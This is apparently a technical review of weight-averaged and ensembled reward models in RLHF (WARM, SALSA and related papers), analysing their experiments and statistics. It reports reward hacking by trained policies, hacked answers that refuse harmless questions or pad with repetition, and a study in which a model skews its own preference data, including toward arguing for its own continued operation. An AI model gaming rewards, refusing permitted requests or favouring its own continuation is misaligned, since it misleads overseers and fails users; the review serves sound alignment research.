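The toy model treats features as separate directions, but cues in text overlap. Longer summaries tend to cover more points, so a reward model that has learned to reward coverage will partly reward length too. Averaging then can't weaken one cue without affecting the other.

Reward models begin as copies of a network that already represents most features of text, and fine-tuning adjusts these representations by small amounts, so it is less realistic to assume that a run either picks up a feature or ignores it. Lin and colleagues analyze this case in a two-layer network. They split its output into a part that comes from the shared starting weights, a part that is linear in the weight changes, and a part that multiplies the change in one layer by the change in the other. Weight averaging and ensembling give exactly the same first two parts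 and differ only in the third, which is tiny when the changes are small.

For example, suppose a feature passes through one weight in each of two layers, and both weights equal 1 in the SFT model. In 20% of runs, the model learns to value the feature and both weights rise to 1.1. The ensemble multiplies the feature by $0.2 \times 1.21 + 0.8 \times 1 = 1.042$, and the weight-averaged model multiplies it by $1.02^2 = 1.0404$. Averaging therefore shrinks the learned part from 0.042 to 0.0404, a cut of about 4%, compared with 80% in the toy model. The cut reaches 80% only if both weights start at zero, so that fine-tuning has to build the feature from nothing. Memorised details of single training pairs may be somewhat like this, but most of what a reward model relies on is not.

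Ramé and colleagues also extend the formula to a network with $L$ layers, where the weight becomes $p^L$. This can't be literally true, because in a 32-layer network a feature that 90% of runs pick up would keep only 3% of its weight, and averaged reward models would barely function. Each transformer layer adds to what earlier layers computed, so a feature doesn't need to be selected again at every layer. Ramé and colleagues leave an analysis under weaker assumptions to future work. The squared formula probably gets the direction of the effect right but greatly overstates its size, which would fit their finding that averages and ensembles were about equally accurate on unfamiliar summaries.

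### Biases that every run learns

The formula weakens features that few runs learn, including any good ones. Lin and colleagues simulated two classifiers that each used 5 reliable cues and 20 unreliable ones. When the classifiers shared 4 reliable cues and 1 unreliable cue, the averaged classifier was right 99.9% of the time after the unreliable cues shifted, against 98.9% for the ensemble. In a similar simulation with no shared cues, both reached 97.8%. The advantage of averaging therefore depends on separate runs sharing mostly reliable cues. Lin and colleagues conjecture that this is common in practice.

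The bias toward long answers in reward modelling is an obvious exception. Length is easy to measure and predicts the label in every batch of data, so every run will learn it, and both $p$ and $p^2$ are close to 1. In the toy model, averaging even strengthens this bias relative to subtler signals. If every run learns to reward length and half of them learn to check whether a summary is faithful to the post, length outweighs faithfulness by 2 to 1 in the ensemble and by 4 to 1 in the weight-averaged model.

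Lin and colleagues evaluated prediction ensembles on a variant of the coloured-digit test from the previous section, with either 32 misleading patches of colour or one. With 32 patches, at one level of shift, a single network was right 49.3% of the time and an ensemble of sixteen 64.9%, because the networks relied on different patches. With one patch, a single network scored 27.9% and an ensemble of sixteen scored 27.8%.

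Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if each reward model relies mainly on length, WARM "is likely to replicate this tendency". They suggest combining WARM with methods that target such shortcuts directly, for instance by retraining the last layer. Another remedy is to balance the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the data before training the reward models. Similarly, averaging can reduce the effect of random labelling errors, but not of a bias that labellers share, such as favouring bullet points.

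### What a single merged model gives up

The conditions that make averaging possible also make shared biases more likely. The members have the same architecture, pre-training, probed layer and preference data. A prediction ensemble has none of these restrictions, so it can combine reward models built on language models from different companies, whose pre-training may have left them with different biases. An averaged reward model can't have this kind of diversity, which may be the only kind that helps with biases from pre-training.

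Merging also hides disagreement between the members, which can warn of unfamiliar answers. *DMoERM* (2024) gives two common rules for turning the scores $r_0,\dots,r_{k-1}$ of an ensemble into one reward:

$$R_{\text{mean}}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=0}^{k-1} r_i(x) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{worst}}(x) = \min_i\, r_i(x)$$

Suppose three reward models score one answer 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9, and another 6, 2 and −2. Both answers have a mean score of 2. The worst-case rule takes the lowest score for each answer, 1.9 and −2, so it steers the policy away from the second answer, whose scores vary widely. A weight-averaged reward model would give both answers a single score of about 2, without showing that variation.

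It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Ramé and colleagues cite a finding by Eisenstein and colleagues that plain averaging of scores often does about as well as rules that take disagreement into account. A developer who keeps the members can recover part of the signal by running them on a sample of the policy's answers. Having ten members score 1% of the answers adds about 10% to the compute needed for scoring, and a growing spread in their scores would be a reason to stop training or collect new labels.

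A reward model can also output a distribution of scores, so that a single network estimates its own uncertainty. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) tests merging on pairs of models that differ only in random seed, and evaluates them on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference pairs. Merging slightly improved an ordinary reward model. It improved a distributional model trained by regression on ratings of separate attributes much more, but worsened one trained by maximum likelihood. This is thin evidence because only one pair of each type was tested, but anyone who merges distributional reward models should compare the merged model with the originals before using it.

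### Merging reward models trained on different data

WARM trains all its members on the same preference pairs, but merging can also combine what models learned from different data. *DogeRM* (2024) merges a general reward model, based on Llama 2, with a language model fine-tuned for mathematics or code. The aim is to judge specialist answers without collecting specialist preference data. A factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 sets the balance between the two models, and the tests covered this range in steps of 0.05. Merging the mathematics and code models into the reward model at the same time improved its performance in both domains, and the method also worked with models based on Mistral.

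Merging models across domains risks the collapse described in the previous section. It can also suppress skills that only one model has, through the same effect that suppresses accidental details. If only one of three merged models has learned to check a proof, the squared formula gives that skill a ninth of its original weight in the toy version of the average, compared with a third in an ensemble. Unequal weights can partly offset this, so the search over $\lambda$ matters more here than in WARM.

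*UMM-RM* (2025) learns the weights instead of searching for them. It begins with a single reward model in which some layers contain several parallel "experts", and after training it merges the experts in each of those layers into one ordinary layer:

$$\Theta_{\text{merge}} = \alpha\,\Theta_0 + \sum_{e=1}^{K-1}\bar g_e\,\Theta_e$$

Here $\Theta_0$ holds the parameters of an expert that all inputs share, which has a fixed weight $\alpha$, and the other $K-1$ experts have weights $\bar g_e$. A short calibration stage adjusts the weights $\bar g_e$, with all other parameters frozen, to reduce the influence of experts prone to reward hacking. Because the experts belong to one model, the method avoids WARM's separate fine-tunings, but experts trained together may also share more of their errors.

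Ramé and colleagues propose an extension that they did not test: merging reward models trained on labels from different groups of people. Each group could keep its data private and share only its model's weights. The toy model suggests that equal merging weights would serve minorities badly. A preference held by one group in four would count for a quarter of its strength in an ensemble, but only a sixteenth in the weight average. Ramé and colleagues also suggest using unequal merging weights to produce a set of personalised policies, instead of forcing all the groups into one compromise.

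## How well merged reward models predict preferences and resist reward hacking

Ramé and colleagues tested WARM on TL;DR, a benchmark of about 123,000 Reddit posts with candidate summaries written by versions of GPT-3. PaLM-L, a large Google language model, labelled the pairs instead of humans, reasoning through each comparison before picking the better summary. The researchers gave it each pair in both orders to cancel out any bias towards the first summary. The reward models were copies of PaLM-XXS, a much smaller model from the same family.

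The simplest measure was pairwise accuracy on 92,000 new pairs of summaries. PaLM-XS, which is larger than PaLM-XXS, wrote these summaries, so they differ from the GPT-3 summaries in the training data. To follow a policy during training, Ramé and colleagues also used a control reward, the score from a separate reward model built on PaLM-XS. This model has the same role as the gold reward model in Gao and colleagues' experiments, but it picked the better summary in 80.1% of the 92,000 pairs, against about 76% for the reward models under test. Ramé and colleagues also used PaLM-L to compare the summaries of two policies and calculated a win rate, but they don't say how they counted ties.

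### Accuracy on new summaries

Averaging two reward models raised accuracy by a fraction of a percentage point. Ramé and colleagues interpolated between the weights of two models for four kinds of pairs: two checkpoints from one run, two runs with different data orders, two with different learning rates, and two that started from different SFT checkpoints. Single models, averages and ensembles all had accuracies between roughly 75.8% and 76.5%. The averages closely matched the ensembles and gained most when the two models were diverse. Averaging more models, up to ten, kept accuracy between about 75% and 77%, regardless of the order in which they were added.

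Ramé and colleagues then swapped the labels on 25% of the training pairs and retrained the reward models. Accuracy on the new summaries fell by around five points, to about 71%, and averaging two models recovered less than one point.

The swapped pairs also show how much a reward model memorises. These models were right on about 77% of ordinary validation pairs, so a model that had ignored the false labels would agree with only about 23% of those labels. The reward models agreed with 45% to 49%, roughly as if they had memorised three false labels in ten. The weight-averaged model agreed with fewer false labels than the ensemble did, by up to about six percentage points for some pairs of models. It was slightly less accurate than the ensemble on the correctly labelled training pairs, similar or better on validation pairs, and better by up to about two points on the new summaries. The squared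 formula in the previous section predicts differences in this direction.

### Picking the best of many summaries

Best-of-$N$ sampling, which keeps the highest-scoring of $N$ answers, tests a reward model without training a policy. Ramé and colleagues did this with an SFT model based on PaLM, which wrote 8 summaries for each of 15,000 posts, and with one based on T5, an older Google model, which wrote 1,000 summaries for each of 1,000 posts. A larger $N$ puts more pressure on the reward model, and the KL divergence from the SFT model measures this pressure:

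$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

This gives 1.2 for 8 summaries and 5.9 for 1,000.

The weight average of six reward models picked summaries with higher control rewards than the weight average of two, which in turn beat the ensemble of the same two models and each of them alone. The gains were modest. The largest gain over the best single reward model was about 0.14 points with the PaLM summaries and 0.35 with the T5 summaries, on control rewards that ran from roughly 3 to 7. With a quarter of the labels swapped, the largest gains nearly doubled, to about 0.25 and 0.6.

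PaLM-L preferred the summaries picked by the weight average of six reward models to randomly chosen ones up to 92.5% of the time. This mostly shows that picking the best of many summaries works, because single reward models also beat random choice easily. In direct comparisons with single models, the average's picks won between about 50% and 62% of the time with clean labels, and up to 70% when some of the training labels had been swapped.

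Ramé and colleagues also repeated the T5 test in Gao and colleagues' design, where the control reward model labels the training pairs itself and so is the true reward. Averaging still did better, but its largest gain over the best single model was about 0.125 points, roughly a third of the gain in the main experiment. Ramé and colleagues note that this labelling changed how much the runs differed from each other, and they consider labels from PaLM-L more realistic. But the smaller gain deserves some weight, because this is the only one of their experiments in which the control reward is certain to be correct.

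### Reinforcement learning

The larger effects appear when a policy trains against the reward model. The policy was a PaLM-XS model trained with a version of REINFORCE, which makes an answer more likely when its reward exceeds the expected reward. In every run the control reward rose at first and later collapsed. With an averaged reward model it rose higher and collapsed later. Averaging six models instead of two raised the peak and delayed the collapse further, while going from six to ten only delayed the collapse.

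The policy trained with the two-model ensemble began reward hacking early. Its control rewards were well below those from a weight average of the same two reward models, even though the two methods had almost the same pairwise accuracy. One possible explanation is that weight averaging produces smoother scores.

The best policy was trained for 3,500 steps against the six-model average. PaLM-L preferred its summaries to the SFT model's in 99.8% of comparisons, and to those of a policy trained for 3,000 steps on the best single reward model in 79.4%. Averaging contributed little to the 99.8% win rate. Under the Bradley–Terry model, win rates of 99.8% and 79.4% correspond to score gaps of 6.2 and 1.35. If PaLM-L's choices followed that model, the policy trained on the single reward model would also have beaten the SFT model about 99.2% of the time.

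The 79.4% win rate comes from comparing policies at two chosen points in training. Ramé and colleagues also compared the policies at equal numbers of steps under three KL penalties. They plotted those win rates on a scale from 20% to 80%, which suggests the advantage depends heavily on the penalty and on when training stops. Almost any method can look good in a late comparison against a policy that has already collapsed. Delaying collapse is still useful, because a developer can't see the true reward and may easily train for too long.

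### Why a fraction of a point can matter

A reward model that misjudges very few answers can still ruin a policy. Suppose one answer in a thousand is mediocre but has a quirk that earns it an extremely high score. Only about 0.2% of random pairs contain such an answer, so misranking all of them would lower pairwise accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. But if a policy generates 1,000 answers and the reward model selects the best, there is a 63% chance that the selected answer has the quirk. With 8 answers, the chance is 0.8%. Reinforcement learning makes the problem worse because it makes the quirk more common until most answers have it.

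Averaging helps if the reward models make different errors. If one model in six overrates an answer by 12 points and the other five score it correctly, the average overrates it by only about 2 points, so a good answer may still win. The win rate after heavy optimisation depends almost entirely on this improvement, which barely changes pairwise accuracy.

This account fits the results, but Ramé and colleagues did not measure how often each reward model badly overrates an answer. The account also doesn't explain why the ensemble did so much worse in reinforcement learning, since an ensemble would dilute a single model's mistake just as well.

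Developers can learn more about an averaged reward model from a best-of-n test than from a 0.3-point gain on a benchmark, which is too small a reason to adopt or reject it. In this test, each reward model picks the best of several hundred answers, and people compare the picks. The test needs no policy training, and selecting from so many answers exposes a reward model's worst mistakes.

### Limits of the WARM experiments

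PaLM-L both labelled the training pairs and judged the policies. If it unduly favours some style of summary, the reward models will learn that bias, the policy will exploit it, and PaLM-L will rate the resulting summaries highly. The experiments can therefore show that a policy has exploited differences between a reward model and PaLM-L, but not differences between PaLM-L and people. The control reward model is a partial check, since it has a larger architecture and was pre-trained separately. Ramé and colleagues cite earlier work in which this kind of labelling agreed with human labellers about as well as human labellers agree with each other, but they did not ask people to judge the final summaries.

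The comparison with ensembles is also uneven. The ensemble always had two members, "for computational reasons", while the weight averages had up to ten. Averaging two models did beat ensembling two, but the experiments don't compare a six-member ensemble with a six-model average. The computational reason is understandable for reinforcement learning but less convincing for best-of-$N$ sampling, where six reward models would have had to score a million T5 summaries once each.

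Ramé and colleagues also ranked their reward models on the same 92,000 pairs that they used to report accuracy. The standard error on that many pairs is about 0.14 points, so the ranking can't have inflated the figures by much, but the gains were only a few tenths of a point. This problem affects the best-of-$N$ and reinforcement learning results less, because they use other summaries. More importantly, all the results come from one task, one family of small reward models and one research group.

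### Prediction ensembles as a yardstick

Researchers used ensembles against reward hacking before anyone averaged reward models' weights. In 2023 Coste and colleagues studied the mean and lowest-score rules from the previous section, and a third rule that subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean. Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, write the third as

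$$R_{\text{UWO}}(x) = \bar r(x) - \alpha\,\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\big(r_i(x)-\bar r(x)\big)^2$$

where $\bar r$ is the mean of the $k$ scores and $\alpha$ sets the size of the penalty. For the answer in the previous section that received scores of 6, 2 and −2, the mean is 2 and the variance is 10.7, so with $\alpha = 0.5$ the reward is −3.3. The answer that received 2.1, 2.0 and 1.9 keeps a reward of almost exactly 2.

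Coste and colleagues concluded that ensembles help against over-optimisation. A second paper from 2023, by Eisenstein and colleagues, concludes more cautiously in its title that ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

Sun and colleagues measured how much ensembles improve ordinary accuracy. They trained five reward models from Llama 3.1 8B on public preference data and tested them on the 2,985 pairs in RewardBench. A single reward model picked the better answer in 82.9% of pairs, and the mean of five did so in 84.8%. The penalised mean reached 84.0%, but the lowest-score rule reached only 82.4%. Weight averaging approximates the mean of the scores, so the mean's gain of about two points is a rough guide to what averaging the weights of five such models might achieve, although Sun and colleagues did not include a weight-averaged model in their ensemble tests.

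Sun and colleagues also examined disagreement between the reward models, a signal that is lost when their weights are averaged. The five models' scores varied about as much on ordinary chat data as on mathematics, legal questions, and Chinese and Japanese text, which were all far from the training data. The disagreement also did not track how many training labels the researchers had reversed. If this holds elsewhere, developers who merge reward models lose little by giving up this signal. However, Sun and colleagues were proposing a rival way to measure uncertainty, so they had no particular reason to get the best out of the ensemble.

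Combining reward models from different families may help more. *HARVE* (Liu, Bo et al., 2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs in which one answer has a deliberate flaw but keeps the length and structure of the correct answer. The models had different weaknesses. When the flawed answer cited a fake or unsupported authority, GRM, a reward model based on Llama 3.2, picked the correct answer 55% of the time, while the 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 reward model did so 84% of the time. When the flawed answer addressed a slightly different question, GRM was right 89% of the time and InternLM2 67%. An ensemble, unlike a weight average, could draw on both models' strengths.

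There are few direct benchmark results for merged reward models. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* reports margins of error of 0.1 to 0.4 points on its RewardBench scores, so the slight gain it found from merging two ordinary reward models could easily be luck. *DogeRM*, which merges reward models with specialist models, reports a 30% improvement on RewardBench's mathematics pairs but only 3% on another benchmark, Auto-J Eval. The gain from a merge may therefore be large on one benchmark and small on another.

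### A test with larger models and an independent judge

*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses WARM as one of the baselines for its own method, and its design fills several gaps in the original WARM experiments. The policies were versions of Llama 3 8B, and the tasks were general dialogue as well as Reddit summaries. The preference data came from people, and the judge, GPT-4, had not labelled the training pairs.

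EPPO adds a penalty to the reward when the energy loss in the policy's last layer drifts from its value in the SFT model. The energy loss is the sum of the absolute values of the numbers entering the layer minus the same sum for the numbers leaving it. It grew during reinforcement learning, and it grew most in answers that hacked the reward. In the experiments, the WARM baseline averaged six reward models, and the ensembles used five.

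Miao and colleagues compared each baseline only with EPPO. The table shows each baseline's win rate against EPPO, calculated from their results by counting a tie as half a win.

| Baseline | Helpful dialogue (%) | Harmless dialogue (%) | AlpacaFarm (%) | Reddit summaries (%) | Mean (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no reinforcement learning | 18.5 | 21.0 | 26.0 | 14.0 | 19.9 |
| Single reward model | 15.5 | 16.0 | 22.0 | 23.5 | 19.3 |
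| Single reward model with KL penalty | 26.0 | 37.5 | 34.5 | 30.5 | 32.1 |
| Ensemble of five, mean score | 22.5 | 22.5 | 29.5 | 34.0 | 27.1 |
| Ensemble of five, lowest score | 33.5 | 25.0 | 39.0 | 31.0 | 32.1 |
| Ensemble of five, penalised mean | 25.5 | 24.0 | 36.0 | 42.0 | 31.9 |
| WARM, six models | 27.5 | 29.0 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 32.4 |

On the three dialogue tests (including AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions), a policy trained on a single reward model did worse against EPPO than the SFT model it started from, so reinforcement learning had apparently made it worse. WARM fixed this on all three and also did far better on summaries. It beat the plain mean of five models on every test, by 3.5 to 6.5 points, and roughly tied with the two ensemble rules that account for disagreement. WARM runs one model instead of five.

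In the KL penalty row, one reward model with a well-chosen penalty did as well on average as WARM with six models. It was better on harmless dialogue and worse on summaries, the task on which Ramé and colleagues developed WARM. Miao and colleagues tried five penalty strengths and kept the best, which takes several policy runs but no extra reward models. Their WARM baseline appears to have had no KL penalty. Ramé and colleagues always used one with WARM, so combining the two might do better than either alone, but we can't tell from this comparison.

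These numbers give only an indirect ranking of the baselines. Two baselines that lose to EPPO equally often may not be equally good, because they may lose on different prompts. Differences of a few points may also be noise. Miao and colleagues had an interest in EPPO winning but less interest in how the baselines ranked against each other, so the comparisons between baselines are more trustworthy than the comparisons with EPPO.

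They also checked for hacking directly by looking at the policies' answers in the internal representation of InfoRM, another reward model, where hacked answers stand out as outliers. WARM and the ensembles left far fewer outliers than a single reward model did, though some remained. In dialogue, the typical hacked answer refused a harmless question or padded a reasonable reply with repetition.

### When the preference data contain a bias

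Averaging reward models should not reduce a bias that they all learn. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026) tested this in *Alignment Tampering*, which studies what happens when the model in training skews its own preference data. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B so that its good answers tended to mention "AI" and its poor answers did not, especially when a prompt contained the words "can you". GPT-4.1 then ranked four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, and the best and worst answers became a training pair. In 41% of the pairs only the preferred answer mentioned "AI", and in 0.1% only the rejected one did.

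When two answers had similar content and differed mainly in whether they mentioned "AI", GPT-4.1 preferred the one without the word 79.4% of the time. When it did choose answers that mentioned "AI", it was choosing them for their quality, which was correlated with the word. Human labellers showed the same pattern.

Hahm and colleagues then gave the reward models 1,000 new pairs of similar answers, one with the word and one without.

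| Reward model | Pairs in which the answer with "AI" scored higher (%) | Mean score with "AI" | Mean score without "AI" | Standard deviation of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 76.9 | 5.84 | 5.23 | 1.68 |
| WARM | 96.8 | 3.44 | 2.80 | 0.97 |
| InfoRM | 87.0 | 4.00 | 3.40 | 1.20 |
| RRM | 62.6 | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.75 |

InfoRM trains the reward model to discard information that doesn't help predict the label. RRM adds training pairs in which the rejected answer comes from a different prompt, so that superficial features appear equally often in chosen and rejected answers.

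WARM had the strongest bias by the first measure because it gave the bonus for the word more consistently, not because its average bonus was much larger (0.64 points, against 0.61 for the single model). If the score gap within a pair is roughly normally distributed, these figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.83 for the single model and 0.35 for WARM. Other variation in the single model's scores often outweighed the bonus, and averaging removed much of that variation. Averaging is meant to do this, but it does harm when the merged models share a bias, because the bias is then outweighed less often.

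The same thing happened when Hahm and colleagues trained a policy with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. With WARM, the share of answers mentioning "AI" rose from 19% to 100%, much faster than with InfoRM, which peaked at 59%, or RRM, which peaked at 67%. A single reward model also ended at 100%. InfoRM and RRM resisted the bias better than WARM, but they also learned less of the answer quality that came with it. When GPT-4.1 compared each policy's answers with those from before reinforcement learning, WARM's win rate was above 90%, counting a tie as half a win, compared with 64% for InfoRM and 70% for RRM.

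The setup is artificial because the researchers deliberately linked quality to the word. But when they mixed biased pairs into ordinary preference data, a 5% share was enough for best-of-$N$ sampling to amplify the bias about as much as it did with fully biased data. They also found amplification with nine other biases, including promoting particular brands and arguing for the model's own continued operation.

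Better reward models didn't fully solve the problem either. Hahm and colleagues tried four reward models from other groups that had never seen the biased data. These models scored the answer without "AI" higher in 70% to 87% of the matched pairs, but best-of-$N$ sampling with them still increased the share of answers that mentioned "AI", because the policy's good answers were the ones that contained it. To break this link between quality and the word, a developer has to change the answers that go into the comparisons, for example by taking some from a different model.

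## Averaging supervised models to make a better reference model

The reinforcement learning objective combines a reward with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Better reward models improve the first term, and a better reference model can improve the second. Developers normally use the SFT model from which the policy starts as the reference, but the objective does not require this. Chegini et al. (2024), in *Model Soup for Better RLHF*, instead used the average of two SFT models, a method they call SALSA (Soup-based Alignment Learning for Stronger Adaptation). They argue that a penalty centred on one SFT model keeps the policy in a narrow region, and that the average is a better centre with more good models around it.

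### The procedure

1. Fine-tune one pre-trained model twice on the same example answers, with different random seeds. This gives two SFT models with weights $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$.
2. Average them to get $\theta_{\text{soup}} = \tfrac12(\theta_1+\theta_2)$, and freeze the result.
3. Start the policy from $\theta_1$ and train it with PPO against a reward model, with a penalty for moving away from the soup.

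The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{soup}}\big)$$

which is the ordinary objective with its sign reversed and a different reference model. SALSA needs one more SFT run than ordinary PPO, but the reinforcement learning itself costs the same.

In ordinary PPO the policy starts out identical to its reference, so the penalty begins at zero, whereas in SALSA the policy starts out different from its reference and the penalty pulls it towards that reference.

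### Reward before any reinforcement learning

Chegini et al. first measured the reward of models interpolated between the SFT models, with no reinforcement learning. Along the line between two SFT models, the average reward peaked near the midpoint. In the triangle formed by three SFT models, reward was higher midway along the sides than at the corners, and highest near the centre.

This result is stronger than linear mode connectivity alone would give. It's also a little surprising, because the SFT models differed only in their random seeds, and evidence from other tasks suggests that seeds alone often give too little diversity. But the map shows a reward model's scores, and the average could score higher partly because of that model's quirks.

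### Win rates against PPO

Chegini et al. compared SALSA with ordinary PPO on three pre-trained models, using GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The prompts came from MT-Bench (80 questions with two turns each), Arena-Hard (500 difficult user requests) and UltraFeedback, the preference dataset they also used in training. SALSA's win rate was between 50.7% and 57.2%, with ties counted as half a win.

The judge called most comparisons a tie, so these percentages hide how few comparisons decided the result. A sign test makes this visible. It drops the ties and asks how often a fair coin would give a split at least as uneven as the one observed. For $W$ wins and $L$ losses, the test statistic is

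$$z = \frac{W-L}{\sqrt{W+L}}$$

and values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance. With Llama2-7B on Arena-Hard, SALSA won 102 comparisons and lost 62. The gap is 40, the square root of 164 is 12.8, and $z$ is 3.1. Two equally good models would produce a gap that large only about 0.2% of the time. On MT-Bench, 29 wins and 21 losses give a $z$ of 1.1, and chance alone would produce such a gap about 26% of the time.

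| Model | Benchmark | Wins | Losses | Ties | Win rate, ties as half (%) | $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | MT-Bench | 29 | 21 | 110 | 52.5 | 1.1 |
| Llama2-7B | Arena-Hard | 102 | 62 | 335 | 54.0 | 3.1 |
| Llama2-7B | UltraFeedback | 477 | 447 | 1,075 | 50.8 | 1.0 |
| Mistral-7B | MT-Bench | 30 | 24 | 105 | 51.9 | 0.8 |
| Mistral-7B | Arena-Hard | 109 | 65 | 326 | 54.4 | 3.3 |
| Mistral-7B | UltraFeedback | 497 | 401 | 1,102 | 52.4 | 3.2 |
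| Gemma-2B | MT-Bench | 37 | 14 | 109 | 57.2 | 3.2 |
| Gemma-2B | Arena-Hard | 154 | 117 | 229 | 53.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemma-2B | UltraFeedback | 174 | 147 | 1,660 | 50.7 | 1.5 |

Taken individually, five of the nine results are unlikely to be chance. A standard correction for running nine tests raises the z-score threshold to about 2.8, which four of them still pass. SALSA came out ahead in all nine, with 1,609 wins, 1,298 losses and 5,051 ties in total. This overall advantage is very unlikely to be luck in the choice of prompts, but the win rate is only 52%, counting ties as half a win.

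The sign test assumes that comparisons are independent, which isn't quite true of MT-Bench, where two comparisons share each question. The test also doesn't account for variation between training runs. The totals match one comparison per prompt, so each row apparently compares one SALSA policy with one PPO policy. Two PPO runs with different seeds might also differ by a point or two.

The PPO baseline is a bigger concern, because PPO hardly improved on the SFT model it started from. In eight of the nine cases its lead was too small to distinguish from chance, with $z$ between 0.2 and 1.3. The exception was Gemma-2B on UltraFeedback (276 wins to 129). On Arena-Hard, the judge rated 91% of the comparisons between Gemma-2B's PPO policy and its SFT model as ties, so the training had apparently changed very little. Chegini et al. suggest that PPO struggled on MT-Bench and Arena-Hard because those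 prompts are unlike the training data. That can't be the whole explanation, because PPO did no better with Llama2-7B and Mistral-7B on UltraFeedback. Beating this baseline is therefore close to beating the SFT model, and easier than beating a well-tuned PPO run.

### Changing the reference

Chegini et al. varied the share of the second SFT model in the average, using Mistral-7B and Arena-Hard, and adjusted the KL coefficient $\beta$ for each share. SALSA's win rate over PPO peaked when the two SFT models had equal shares. It was only 43.1% when the second SFT model alone was the reference.

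That last number is odd because the two SFT models differ only in their seeds, so neither should be a much worse reference than the other. Yet switching from one to the other did more harm than averaging did good. The paper's explanation is that the policy moved towards the second model and settled in a lower-reward region near it. If so, moving the policy away from its starting point is itself harmful, and the averaged reference has to overcome part of this harm, since it also lies away from the starting point.

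They also averaged more than two SFT models with Llama2-7B. The win rate rose with the number of models, which fits the reward map, but they averaged only two in the main experiments to save compute.

The most informative ablation (a test that removes or replaces one part of a method) kept both SFT models separate and averaged the two penalties:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_1\big)+\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_2\big)\Big]$$

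This did not beat PPO. Its win rate was 48.4% on one benchmark (69 wins, 85 losses) and 47.2% on the other (20 wins, 29 losses). Both results give $z = -1.3$, so we can't conclude that it was worse than PPO either. Judging by the published totals, the labels of the two benchmarks seem to have been swapped. Chegini et al. conclude that averaging the weights is crucial.

A later theoretical result makes this ablation more puzzling. *Theoretical Analysis of KL-regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) proves that a weighted sum of KL penalties equals a single KL penalty plus a constant that the policy can't affect. The single reference is the normalised geometric mean of the separate ones:

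$$\hat\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_1(y|x)^{1/2}\,\pi_2(y|x)^{1/2}}{\sum_{y'}\pi_1(y'|x)^{1/2}\,\pi_2(y'|x)^{1/2}}$$

Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, and one SFT model gives them probabilities of 80% and 20% while the other gives 20% and 80%. Their normalised geometric mean gives each answer 50%. A policy that matches it has a divergence of 0.22 from each SFT model, so its average penalty before multiplying by $\beta$ is 0.22, which is the lowest possible.

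The two-penalty version therefore uses a prediction ensemble of the two SFT models as its reference. Weight averaging approximates such an ensemble, so the two methods should behave similarly, but one difference may matter. A language model normalises its probabilities at every token. If the soup's raw outputs are roughly the mean of the two models' raw outputs, the two-penalty version gives a larger penalty than the soup at each token where the SFT models disagree. In the example above, the extra penalty is 0.22 for a single token. This adds up over a long answer, which favours shorter answers. The same $\beta$ then penalises the policy more in the two-penalty version, so the comparison depends on how carefully each version was tuned.

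Experiments with multiple references that can't be averaged because their architectures differ also disagree. *Multi-Reference Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2024) extends DPO to several references and reports that two were consistently better than one, and three better still. Wu and Echarghaoui (2025), in *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs*, trained a small Qwen model with seven references from five model families and found the opposite. For six of the seven references, DPO with that reference alone beat every multiple-reference method on one dataset and all but one on the other. They measured how often the trained model gave the preferred answer in a held-out pair the higher probability, not the quality of the answers it wrote. They conclude that the reference mostly keeps the text coherent, while nearly all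 of the useful signal comes from the preference pairs. If that also holds for PPO, improving the reference would help little.

### What the penalty constrains

The KL coefficient was 0.2 for PPO and 0.01 for SALSA, so SALSA constrains the policy far less. When Chegini et al. tried PPO at 0.01, it produced gibberish, while SALSA reached its best win rate at that setting. They take this as evidence that the average has a wider region of good models around it, so the policy can drift further from it than from a single SFT model before its answers break down.

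The formula for the best policy, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, shows how a better reference can help. Suppose a prompt has a good answer with a score of 1 and a bad one with a score of 0. An SFT model picks the good answer 20% of the time, and the soup picks it 30% of the time. At $\beta = 1$, the best policy picks the good answer 40% of the time with the SFT model as its reference and 54% with the soup. At $\beta = 0.2$, the figures are 97.4% and 98.5%. At $\beta = 0.01$, both are almost exactly 100%.

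So a higher-reward reference should help most when the penalty is strong, but SALSA works only when it is weak. Real training stops long before it reaches the best policy, so the formula doesn't rule out a benefit, but any benefit has to come from how the policy changes during training. A weak penalty still deters gibberish, because any sensible reference gives gibberish an extremely low probability. But that deterrent should be about as strong with one SFT model as with the soup, so the formula doesn't explain why PPO broke down at 0.01 and SALSA didn't.

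In this formula, answers with equal scores keep the relative probabilities that the reference gave them, however small $\beta$ is. If the SFT model prefers one of two equally good solutions by 95 to 5, so does the best policy. Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, prove a version of this for a simplified setting and conclude that reinforcement learning with a KL penalty can't make a policy more diverse than the one it started from. *GIFT* (2026) argues that supervised fine-tuning concentrates probability on answers like the examples, so a penalty centred on an SFT model that is too concentrated discourages almost any exploration. It proposes changing the supervised stage itself. Averaging may produce a less concentrated reference with less compute, but Chegini et al. did not measure diversity.

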